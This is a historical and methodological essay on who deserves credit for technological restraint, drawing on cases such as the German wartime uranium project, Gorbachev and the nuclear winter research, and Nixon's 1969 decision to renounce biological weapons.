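# Scientists, Politicians and the Restraint of Dangerous Technologies

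## What restraint means and how credit for it is assigned

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, or at least not to deploy, a technology that somebody could have built. Governments have closed germ-weapon programmes, agreed by treaty to stop testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Researchers have at times halted their own experiments. In most of these cases scientists warned or advised and politicians signed, and historians and political scientists disagree about which group was responsible for the restraint. Some credit neither and point instead to protesters or to weak interest in the weapon. The answer matters to the current dispute over who should lead restraint in artificial intelligence.

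Restraint is more common than people tend to think. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of possible cases, including a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan and the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. By his count, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But the list is generous, since it includes delays that had nothing to do with danger. For centuries, for example, investors didn't build sawmills in England because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

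### Instruments and people

A restraint regime is the set of rules, agreements and practices by which governments or researchers ban, shut down, limit or pause a technology. A programme shutdown is narrower: a government ends its own effort to develop or produce something, and needs no other country's consent. A moratorium is a pause that its makers intend to lift; researchers can declare one themselves, or a government can order it. The argument over credit turns mostly on these cases, one of which is a refusal:

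| Date | Technology or research | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| From 1939 | Publication of findings on nuclear fission | Voluntary withholding of papers by physicists and some journals |
| 1949–1950 | The hydrogen bomb | None: advisers proposed restraint and President Truman ordered the work to go on |
| 1945 onwards | National nuclear weapons programmes | Shutdowns by individual governments |
| 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Treaty |
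| 1969 | US biological weapons | Programme shutdown, followed by an international convention in 1972 |
| 1972 | US and Soviet missile defences | Treaty |
| 1974–1977 | Experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | Voluntary moratorium, the Asilomar conference (1975), federal guidelines (1976), a city ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts (1977) |
| 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Treaty |
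| 2012 | Experiments that made bird flu spread between mammals | Voluntary moratorium |

In this report, scientists are researchers and engineers who act as technical experts. Some are insiders who advise a government from an official post, and others are outsiders who sign petitions and campaign. Politicians are elected or appointed leaders with authority to decide, such as presidents, ministers and legislators. A president's science adviser therefore counts as a scientist, even in a senior post.

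A few people were both scientists and politicians. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister when governments negotiated the ozone treaty, had worked as a research chemist. More people were neither, including the career diplomats who draft treaty texts and the military officers who tell leaders whether they would miss a weapon if it were given up. General Leslie Groves decided how much any one physicist on the American atomic bomb project could know. A historian who sorts everyone into scientists and politicians will credit such people's work to one group or the other.

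### The stages of restraint

Restraint involves several jobs, and the same person rarely does them all. People have to notice the danger and give warning, get the problem onto the government's agenda (the short list of problems leaders spend time on), design options, and choose among them. A treaty must also be negotiated and ratified. Ratification is the formal act by which a state binds itself, and a US president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to do it. Somebody also has to enforce the restraint for as long as it lasts.

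Political scientists have divided policymaking in this way since the 1950s, and have argued ever since about whether the stages come in order. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews the debate. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972 that organisations often have solutions before they find problems to apply them to, which fits rather well with a scientist who has already drafted a treaty. John Kingdon built on this idea in 1984, arguing that problems, proposals and political circumstances develop separately, in "streams", and meet only in brief windows that a crisis or a persistent advocate may open. The stages are better understood as the tasks involved in making policy than as the order in which they happen.

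In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) propose a research framework in which experts in the subject (an "epistemic community") define the problem, experts in policy tools develop the alternatives, and people with authority choose among them. They acknowledge that these groups share members. How much the groups overlap has to be investigated in each case.

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Signé reports that later scholars had to extend Kingdon's model because so many issues reached the agenda but went no further. Nicole Herweg and colleagues separated the moment when a proposal takes shape from the moment when a government adopts it, which is when vetoes and party numbers matter. Michael Howlett and colleagues added that participation narrows to formal authorities at the decision and widens again afterwards. A physicist can therefore deserve nearly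 all the credit for a warning but none for the treaty that came ten years later, whose ratification may have depended on a senator who never followed the physics. Credit also depends on the policy instrument. When a president can close a programme by order, negotiation and ratification are unnecessary, and the adviser with access to the president matters more.

### Four accounts of who deserves the credit

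One school of thought gives scientists the main credit because they supply the knowledge and the ideas. A minister cannot worry about a chain reaction until someone has described it, and when a subject is new, experts often write the warning and also draft the options that politicians choose from. But governments ignore many expert proposals, so the existence of a good one cannot explain why a government adopted it or why it did so when it did.

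A less flattering account is that politicians decide for reasons of their own, such as money, elections or rivals abroad, and use scientists as cover. Christina Boswell's work explains how this can happen, though it concerns bureaucracies in general, not weapons. Boswell (2008), in *The political functions of expert knowledge*, distinguishes the instrumental use of knowledge, where it shapes the decision, from two symbolic uses: an organisation gains legitimacy by being seen to consult experts, and it gains support for a position it already holds. Boswell (2020), in *The Return of the Expert*, written early in the Covid-19 pandemic, also describes advice as a kind of insurance policy, since a government that followed the science can blame the science if things go wrong. The scientists may still be correct and sincere, but a leader's public thanks to them are poor evidence that their advice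 influenced the decision.

Some accounts also credit the public with restraint. Nina Tannenwald studied why the United States never used nuclear weapons again after 1945. As Collier (2011) summarises her argument in *Understanding Process Tracing*, horror at the bombings began in public opinion and grew into a taboo that policymakers came to share. Her argument concerns the use of a weapon, not its development. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser make a related case about research in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They examine nuclear secrecy, DNA experiments and the polygraph, and find that scientists never had sole control and that voluntary moratoria have rarely if ever been enough. They chose these three histories to illustrate their argument for democratic oversight, so the essay explains that position well but is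 weak evidence for it. Public alarm also does not turn into policy by itself. Thomas Birkland's work, which Signé cites, found that the effect of disasters and crises on the agenda depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to exploit them.

The least flattering explanation for restraint is that the technology was of little use to its owner. Maas accepts this for some cases, in which leaders seem to have thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as worries about risk. But he warns that once a state has dropped a weapon, observers tend to assume that it was never viable, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been. He finds a few cases where concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been genuine, and others where restraint resulted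 from infighting between institutions.

All four accounts can be partly true of the same decision. A weapon that the generals do not want is easier to denounce and to give up, and protesters often get their facts from scientists. The accounts differ on what would have happened if one of these elements had been missing.

### What would have happened otherwise

In an invented case, a country's army is developing a corrosive fog. In March, a chemist at the government laboratory writes to the defence minister that the wind would blow the fog back over the country's own troops. In June, the army takes delivery of a rocket that can destroy the same targets, so it would now lose almost nothing by giving up the fog. In September, the minister closes the programme and cites the chemist's letter in parliament. The laboratory credits the chemist with ending the programme, the minister's biographer credits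 the minister, and a sceptic credits the rocket.

The counterfactual test is to remove one element and ask whether the closure would still have come as early and as fully. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explains why students of single cases can hardly avoid it. Statisticians define "degrees of freedom" as the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. One closure with three candidate causes gives 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, which is too few to weigh the causes against each other. The analyst has to add cases, and Fearon sees only two ways to do so. One can imagine a September without the letter, or look for other weapons programmes, some with a warning and some without.

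It is hard to know what would have happened in an imagined case. Comparing real cases has a less obvious problem, which is that they may also differ in some other way that is correlated with the supposed cause. Suppose scientists get a hearing mostly about weapons that armies already find useless. A comparison across programmes would then credit the scientists' letters with closures that happened because the weapons were useless. Comparison therefore also relies on a counterfactual assumption, that the other causes of closure would not have differed systematically if the warnings had been about different programmes. Fearon doesn't firmly say whether counterfactual arguments can be trusted, but he asks people who use them to do so openly.

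The test can give several results for the fog. If the army would have kept both weapons had nobody written, the letter was a necessary cause of the closure. If the treasury would have cancelled the fog as soon as the rocket arrived, whatever anyone thought about the wind, the rocket was a sufficient cause, and the letter affected little beyond what the minister told parliament. A third possibility is that a budget review would have ended the programme two years later anyway, so the letter changed only the timing. That may still matter a great deal if the army would have used the fog in those two years. In this third case, the letter caused the closure in September but did not cause the country to end up without fog, so whether to call it a cause depends on how narrowly one describes the event.

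Causes also work in combination. *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu, 2009) lists five types of cause, including one that philosophers call INUS, which is a necessary part of a combination that is enough to produce the outcome, though another combination could also have produced it. The letter and the rocket together might have closed the programme when neither would have done so alone, while a lost war might have closed it without either. It would be hard to divide credit between the letter and the rocket by percentage, and there may be no correct division.

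The simple test breaks down when two causes were each enough. If either the letter or the rocket alone would have ended the fog, then removing one of them would not have prevented the closure, and neither passes the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple definition of this kind. It helps to treat causation as a matter of degree, as García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019) do in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* by asking how much of history one would have to rewrite. If only a large and implausible change could produce the closure without the letter, the letter was close to necessary. If the closure would still happen under many different circumstances as long as the letter arrived, the letter was close to sufficient. An important cause, on their account, should score well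 above 50 per cent on one of these scales and clearly above zero on both. The percentages are shares of imagined worlds, so they are judgements in numerical form, but a historian who uses them has to say which worlds they have in mind.

### Following the documents

Process tracing limits speculation by following a decision step by step through the evidence to see which causes were at work. Collier sorts the evidence by how much it can prove. A diary entry showing that the minister had lunch with the chemist in May is a "straw in the wind", which is only suggestive. The date the letter reached the ministry provides a "hoop test". An October stamp would rule out the chemist's claim, but an April stamp would only leave it possible. A "smoking gun" would be a note in the minister's hand, beside the paragraph on wind, ordering the closure for that reason. The absence of such a note would prove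 little, because ministers do not annotate everything they read.

Evidence is "doubly decisive" if it confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. In the fog case, this might be an order to continue the programme, signed in July after the rocket arrived, that the minister withdrew on reading the letter. Such evidence is rare, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker pieces. Collier stresses that how much a document proves also depends on what one already believes about its writer. The note in the margin, for example, is weak evidence if one suspects that the minister wanted cover, because a minister with that motive would have written the same thing.

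### Cases that nobody looks at

Even perfect documents about one closure cannot show how often warnings work. Selection bias is the error of judging influence only from cases where restraint succeeded, or only from those that left records. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments suppressed organised labour during years of fast growth, and concluded that suppression helped. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample, slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often; repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation, and more repression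 went with slightly slower growth.

If a historian examines ten weapons programmes that were shut down and finds a worried scientist in each, the finding means little until somebody has looked at the programmes that governments kept, where scientists may have worried just as much. Refusals such as Truman's in 1950 are therefore as informative as the successes. It is less clear whether the full set of cases should be every dangerous technology, every weapons programme, or only those about which someone gave warning. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should trouble even researchers who do not want to generalise, but also that its critics have sometimes misunderstood one another because they had different comparisons in mind.

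Lost records also distort the picture. Maas observes that people remember new weapons and broken treaties but largely forget technologies that nobody built, so any count of restraint is probably too low. Some of the people involved must be forgotten too. The chemist may publish a memoir about the fog, but there will probably be no memoir from the budget official who first noticed that the army was paying for two ways of hitting the same target.

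## What scientists and leaders said afterwards about their own part

The people involved in a decision usually explain it long before the archives open, so early accounts of who deserves credit rest largely on memoirs and interviews. The most disputed example comes from Germany, which began military research on uranium in September 1939 with some of the world's best physicists but ended the war without an atomic bomb. Some of those physicists later suggested that they had held back the work on moral grounds. If they did, this would be one of the strongest cases of scientists restraining a technology, because no politician helped them.

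### The story of the withheld bomb

The journalist Robert Jungk spread the claim in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a bestseller first published in German in 1956. The claim relied heavily on a visit that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker made to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. According to the Deutsches Museum, the two men later said they had wanted Bohr to help persuade Allied physicists not to build atomic bombs either. In 1957 they and sixteen other scientists publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons for West Germany, which made the story easier to believe. Thomas Powers developed the claim in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg had deliberately discouraged the project.

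Heisenberg was more cautious than his defenders. *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk* shows that in November 1956 he told Jungk that Jungk's book described the atmosphere among atomic scientists very well. But in a 1957 letter, excerpted in the American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen?* (2008), he warned that his memory of the talk with Bohr might deceive him. He wrote that he had spoken only in allusions because German agents were watching Bohr. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *When bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) that Heisenberg only ever hinted that the Germans might have made no bomb because they didn't really want one.

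Bohr read part of Heisenberg's account of their meeting in the Danish edition of Jungk's book and drafted a reply. He never sent it. According to the Niels Bohr Archive, the draft was found in his copy of the book some years after his death, and his family released it only in 2002. Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* quotes Bohr as amazed "to see how much your memory has deceived you". Bohr also wrote that he remembered every word, but he was writing some sixteen years after the meeting. An essay in The New York Review of Books treats it as settled that Heisenberg told Bohr that atomic bombs were possible and might decide a long war, and that Germany had a programme. His reasons for telling Bohr are still disputed.

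### What the microphones recorded

There is a much earlier record of what the German scientists said, made without their knowledge. In the summer of 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and listened through microphones in the walls. All but one had taken part in the uranium project. On 6 August they learned that an American atomic bomb had fallen on Hiroshima. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the historian Mark Walker traces how their explanations changed over the next few days.

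At first they did not believe the news, and Heisenberg attributed it to "some dilettante in America". After the nine o'clock broadcast they argued about whether Germany could have done the same. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government assign 120,000 men to the work. He meant that they would not have dared to ask for so much, not that they had moral objections to the weapon.

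They also discussed whether they had wanted to succeed. Weizsäcker proposed that they had not built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, the chemist who discovered nuclear fission, replied at once that he did not believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, told a colleague that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, since he might not have wanted a bomb himself but could not speak for everyone. Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. He later told Hahn that they had not wanted Hitler to win, and that they might have succeeded if they had felt able, like the Americans, to put victory above everything else.

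In a letter to his son, Max von Laue, the only member of the group who had not worked on uranium, set out their emerging explanation for not building a bomb. He wrote that Germany would never have provided the money or the staff, that nobody had thought a bomb possible soon, and that basically none of them had wanted to give Hitler one. The group then drafted a statement for outsiders, and its key passage gave only the technical reason.

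Walker thinks the men were constructing a legend in these conversations. The recordings support him on Weizsäcker's version, which two colleagues can be heard rejecting, but they do not show that all the men invented their misgivings. Several told one another they were glad not to have built a bomb, though that does not mean they had refused to build one. Even Heisenberg's remark to Hahn describes a lack of enthusiasm rather than a decision to hold back.

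### What the army decided

Army officers had made the decision more than three years earlier. In December 1941, as the campaign in Russia went badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office, which ran the uranium project, reviewed it in February 1942, decided not to attempt industrial production of a bomb, and handed the work back to the Reich Research Council, a research-funding body. In Walker's account, Germany had little need of a wonder weapon until it no longer seemed to be winning, and by then it could not wait for one.

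This explanation does not depend on anyone having had moral scruples. Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, gives a similar one. He says Heisenberg found that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too much industry and too many years, and the government dropped it. A remark Heisenberg made at Farm Hall is also hard to reconcile with Powers's account. He recalled that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues had convinced the political authorities that it could be done, and had received large funds for the first time. If he had been discouraging the project, he probably would not have described its success with officials in that way.

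### Whether there was a bomb to withhold

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, ask what Germany could have built if it had tried. They take costs, staff numbers and timetables from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and use Germany's V-2 rocket programme to judge what its economy could support. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks, while Germany's wartime nuclear research cost about 10 million.

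Heisenberg was right to be pessimistic about a uranium bomb, which Germany did not have the means to build. Such a bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of the war used close to 1 per cent of US electricity. German researchers gave up one separation method in 1941 and never got centrifuges past the experimental stage.

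Plutonium was cheaper, because a reactor makes it from ordinary uranium and chemists can then separate it. The American plutonium works at Hanford cost about half as much as the V-2. But German scientists could learn of this route only in June 1940, from an American article, and the bombs would have had to be ready by about the time of the Allied invasion in June 1944. A reactor running on natural uranium produces about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. At that rate, a 100-megawatt reactor would need 80 days to make the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb:

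6,000 g ÷ (0.75 g × 100) = 80 days

Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction during the war. All the uranium metal it produced in those years, about 13,700 kilograms, would have filled less than a seventh of one modest American reactor. Popp and colleagues conclude that a few plutonium bombs were barely possible, and only if Germany had started a determined, well-organised project by about mid-1940.

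Popp and colleagues attach most weight to what the German scientists did not work out. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, needed only a few days to write a memorandum explaining how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would work, which gave the British government something to decide on. Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent. Heisenberg's description of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and what he described was closer to a reactor running out of control. Popp and colleagues therefore say that the German bomb programme never started, so it cannot be said to have failed.

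The moral claim can hold only if the German scientists knew how to make a bomb, since people cannot withhold a weapon they do not know how to make. Process tracing calls this kind of check a hoop test. Historians disagree about whether the claim passes. Wellerstein notes that army scientists in 1942 estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which was essentially right, but no surviving record shows who made the estimate. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), a letter to the journal Nature, supports the historian Paul Rose's charge that Walker misread the technical documents and credited the Germans with too much understanding. Wellerstein thinks some of them understood a bomb fairly well and others were confused.

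Walker and Popp's group also disagree about how hard the physicists tried. Walker says it depends on what one means by trying, because the state never made the industrial effort but the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and that Heisenberg found time to publish a book on cosmic rays. He also helped to block a plan to move Bohr's cyclotron, a machine that could have made traces of plutonium for study, from Copenhagen to Germany. This is the closest thing to obstruction in their paper, though he may have been protecting a colleague's laboratory. They say nobody will ever know whether the physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime.

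The German physicists' inaction may have mattered a little. A German version of the Birmingham memorandum in 1940 might have given the army a reason to spend more. But Germany had just beaten France and nobody in power was looking for an atomic bomb, so even eager physicists would probably have ended the war without one. There is no good evidence that the German physicists were refusing to build a bomb.

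Witnesses on the winning side had interests too. Walker recalled in Physics Today in 1990 that when he began his research, nearly all the literature derived from either Heisenberg's defense of his own conduct or a polemic by Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the German project. Wellerstein adds that after Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's publicists played up the idea of a race with Germany, partly because it seemed to justify their own bomb.

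### A leader who credited the scientists

Politicians sometimes give scientists more credit than the evidence supports. In 1983 American and Soviet researchers calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", with freezing temperatures even in summer. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and soon began to negotiate deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, say that the theory helped end the arms race. Several of them had worked on the theory, and they write of their pride that "science speaking truth to power had actually worked".

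Their main evidence is an interview Gorbachev gave in September 2000, published as Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000). He said that knowledge of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". He was in New York to chair a forum on global problems, he headed an environmental organisation, and the interviewer had asked whether the environment now needed steps as daring as his disarmament. It suited the occasion to say that environmental science had already influenced a superpower.

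Gorbachev had said less in an interview of August 1994 than he did six years later. The historian Vladislav Zubok quotes the earlier interview in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*. Gorbachev said he had felt no drama on taking charge of the Soviet arsenal because he already knew how destructive it was: "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" The remark shows that he knew about the research when he took office, but not that it was a reason for what he did next. In 2015 he told Der Spiegel that without nuclear disarmament relations with the West would have stayed at a dead end, and he agreed that the economic burden of the arms race had played a role.

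Notes taken at the time point mostly to other causes. In 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner council, that the country would lose a new arms race because it was "at the limit of our capabilities". Zubok gives most weight to Gorbachev's programme of domestic reform and the idealism that went with it, and also credits the Chernobyl disaster, antinuclear scientists and Western leaders. The notes also need to be read with care, because Gorbachev was trying to win over colleagues who wanted money for the civilian economy, and had as much reason to stress cost in the Politburo as to stress science in New York.

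Scientists had access to Gorbachev. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who founded a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat, had been his friend since their student days, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and Zubok places Velikhov among his inner advisers from late 1985. But some claims about what the science achieved are too strong. Zubok reports that the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that a nuclear war cannot be won. KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), a university's announcement of a prize for one of its own staff, credits nuclear winter research with helping to persuade Gorbachev and Reagan of this.

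The historian Paul Rubinson, in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014), complains that historians have largely dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement, and argues that it influenced debate in both the United States and the Soviet Union. His claim about Gorbachev is modest. Knoblauch's review (2014) summarises him as saying that the US Congress largely ignored the theory while some Soviet leaders listened, and that it was one of many causes that helped to end the Cold War. Another historian, Lawrence Badash, concluded that the theory did little to shape policy and found that the Reagan administration used it to argue for deterrence and missile defence. Reagan's public acceptance of the science in 1985 is therefore weak evidence that it restrained him. Rubinson's position on Gorbachev seems about right, but his article also cites the Salon interview, so it is not a second, independent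 source for the remark made there.

Gorbachev had a further reason to prefer the scientific explanation. It made him look wiser than if he had changed course because the Soviet Union ran out of money. In a discussion printed in Peace Magazine as *Our common home*, a questioner put to him the common Western argument that Reagan's military build-up had forced the change.

### Rules for weighing testimony

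The date of a statement matters, as does any change between statements. Gorbachev described nuclear winter in 1994 as something he knew about, but by 2000 he was calling it a great stimulus. An early statement is not necessarily reliable either, since Weizsäcker produced his explanation at Farm Hall within hours.

It also helps to ask who gained from a statement. A motive to exaggerate does not make a statement false, but remarks that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Hahn and Bagge had good reason to accept a version of events that flattered them, but both rejected it in private. People who repeat a story may also gain from it, including prize committees and the scientists whose work it praises.

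Documents from the time are the best check on what people later said, as long as the relevant ones survive. Matthew Meselson's recollections of how the United States gave up biological weapons, for example, are more useful because historians can compare them with declassified papers. A missing record is evidence against someone's account only if somebody would normally have made one. A large bomb project would have left orders and budgets, but a physicist who quietly chose not to pursue an idea might have left nothing.

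Testimony can be the only evidence of private motives and unrecorded conversations, such as those in which Leo Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists to keep quiet about fission. Gorbachev recalled an exercise in which he had to respond to a simulated missile attack. He said he refused to press the button "even for training purposes". A record of the exercise might confirm that he gave no order, but probably only he could explain why.

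## The declassified record of the US decision to give up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he did the same for toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentioned the decision in his memoirs, as Wampler notes in *The September 11th Sourcebooks* (2001), but the government has since declassified many of the memos, minutes and telephone notes on it. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker examined the decision in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) and again, with Erin Mahan, in a 2009 study for the National Defense University.

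### A warning that Johnson did not act on

The US Army had been developing germ weapons since 1942. By the late 1960s it had stocks of two lethal bacteria (those that cause anthrax and tularemia), three microbes meant to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, according to Tucker's *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000).

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned of the programme in 1963 during a summer job at the government's arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls touring Fort Detrick, the Army's germ-weapons laboratory in Maryland, and asking why it made anthrax. A colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop. Unlike most countries, the United States could afford nuclear weapons, so it had nothing to gain from showing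 the world a cheap way to kill a city's population.

Meselson wrote papers for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose director asked McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, to look into the subject. Bundy replied that he was too busy. Edsall and Meselson (1966) later asked scientists to sign a letter to President Lyndon Johnson, and the first signers included the physicists Felix Bloch and Freeman Dyson. More than 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), but Johnson kept the biological weapons programme.

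Meselson believes that his friendship with Kissinger mattered most to Nixon's decision. The two had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and ate lunch in the same kitchen. Meselson had also been on joking terms with Bundy, who hired him at Harvard, yet a good argument and a friend close to the president had not been enough under Johnson. Something else must therefore have changed by 1969.

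### Laird asks for a review

In March 1968 the Army tested nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and accidentally killed thousands of sheep grazing nearby. (Tucker's 2000 article gives the number as 3,000, and his study with Mahan gives 6,000.) US forces in Vietnam were also using tear gas and herbicides, which drew criticism at home and abroad. None of these were biological weapons, but people tended to discuss them all together as "CBW", or chemical and biological warfare. The government said very little about any of it. On 7 April 1969 a New York Times editorial, quoted in the chronology CBW Events, complained that since 1964 nobody had been able to find out even how much the government was spending.

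On 30 April Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, wrote to Kissinger recommending an immediate review, because he expected the criticism to grow. Kissinger agreed on 9 May. On 28 May a directive, National Security Study Memorandum 59, ordered the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser to study the whole subject. The papers show that Laird moved first, although the Nixon Foundation's account begins with Nixon asking Kissinger to explore the matter. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, by the State Department's historians, describes a memo from that August on which Laird reminded his staff of his role in a handwritten note: "As you know I requested this study and I'm most interested in it".

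Scientists deserve some indirect credit for putting the subject on the agenda, since they were among the critics Laird was worried about. But the memos that started the review came from Laird, Kissinger and Kissinger's staff.

### How the options took shape

The National Security Council staff found no coherent national policy to review. Several groups produced one over the next five months, with scientists working inside and outside the government.

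The inside group was a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, on which Meselson served. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations and sent them to Kissinger on 22 October. According to Wampler's summary of the memo, DuBridge also asked for wide publicity because he thought years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical.

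Outside the government, Meselson and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty chaired a one-day meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts on 25 July. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported the results to Kissinger in a letter. The participants thought germ weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. They were more tolerant of chemical weapons and accepted that a limited stock in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had its own. James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, made the boldest suggestion, that the United States unilaterally ban the use, manufacture, stockpiling and research of biological weapons but keep the right to answer a germ attack by other means. Nixon announced a similar policy four months later, though he kept defensive research. Michael Guhin, the member of Kissinger's staff who later briefed him on toxins, was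 at the meeting and could have carried the idea back.

In the summer of 1969 Britain offered the Geneva disarmament talks a draft treaty that banned only biological weapons, while the Soviet Union proposed to ban chemical weapons too. Charles Yost, the US ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington didn't settle its position.

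The Pentagon was the slowest contributor. Its offices produced conflicting papers, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. The final report, dated 10 November, listed three options: keeping a full biological arsenal, keeping only incapacitating weapons, or keeping only research. If Nixon chose research only, he also had to decide whether it should cover offensive as well as defensive work.

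### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon met the National Security Council for an hour and three quarters on 18 November. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. Meselson was not there, and DuBridge was the only scientific adviser present.

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping the weapons. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, and that the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start within 30 days but would take two or three years to reopen if it closed. He also argued that nobody could verify what the enemy had, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond. But he said that a germ attack would call for a massive conventional or nuclear response, which left little use for germ weapons.

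DuBridge said that germs were too slow for retaliation, since the disease might take two weeks to appear and the reply another two. Laird went further and openly disagreed with his generals, saying that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them but continue research on immunisation. Wheeler had already given way, telling the meeting that the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like a minimal programme aimed at defence. William Rogers, the secretary of state, remarked that there was not really much disagreement.

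Laird was trying to protect the chemical arsenal. He complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, which he thought necessary for deterrence, and he wanted the government to stop treating the two as one subject. He had been telling his staff this since the summer. Nixon's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), starts by abolishing the term "CBW". This is unusually direct evidence of Laird's influence, because Nixon adopted his particular demand.

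### Nixon's reasons

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons were unpredictable, potentially uncontrollable and capable of causing global epidemics. Tucker, in his 2000 article, calls these claims demonstrably false. The Army had run 20 night-time tests over the Pacific in 1964, and in the largest a 32-mile-long cloud of bacteria drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. None of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic.

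DuBridge, however, had told the meeting that nobody knew how a germ weapon would spread and that he was unsure about epidemics. He may not have known the Army's results, or found them less convincing than Tucker does. If Tucker is right, scientific advice helped end the programme partly by understating how well the weapons worked.

In the minutes, Nixon gives few reasons of his own and talks mainly about how to present the decision. He wanted a positive statement that would show "the right leadership" while keeping national security in mind. He also proposed moving some biological programmes to the health department, since the government could "still get all the information you need" and the change "relaxes the scientists". Wampler quotes a diary entry by Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman, which says that after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not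 have achieved this. Nixon clearly expected the decision to bring him credit, but that credit would not have been worth the conflict if the Joint Chiefs had been ready to fight for the weapons.

### Which causes mattered

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because the same people discussed them at the same meeting. The Dugway accident and the criticism over Vietnam both involved chemical agents, so if scandal had been the main cause, Nixon should have given up the chemical arsenal first. He kept it and gave up biological weapons, which had embarrassed the government much less. The obvious difference is that Laird and the generals thought chemical weapons were useful in war.

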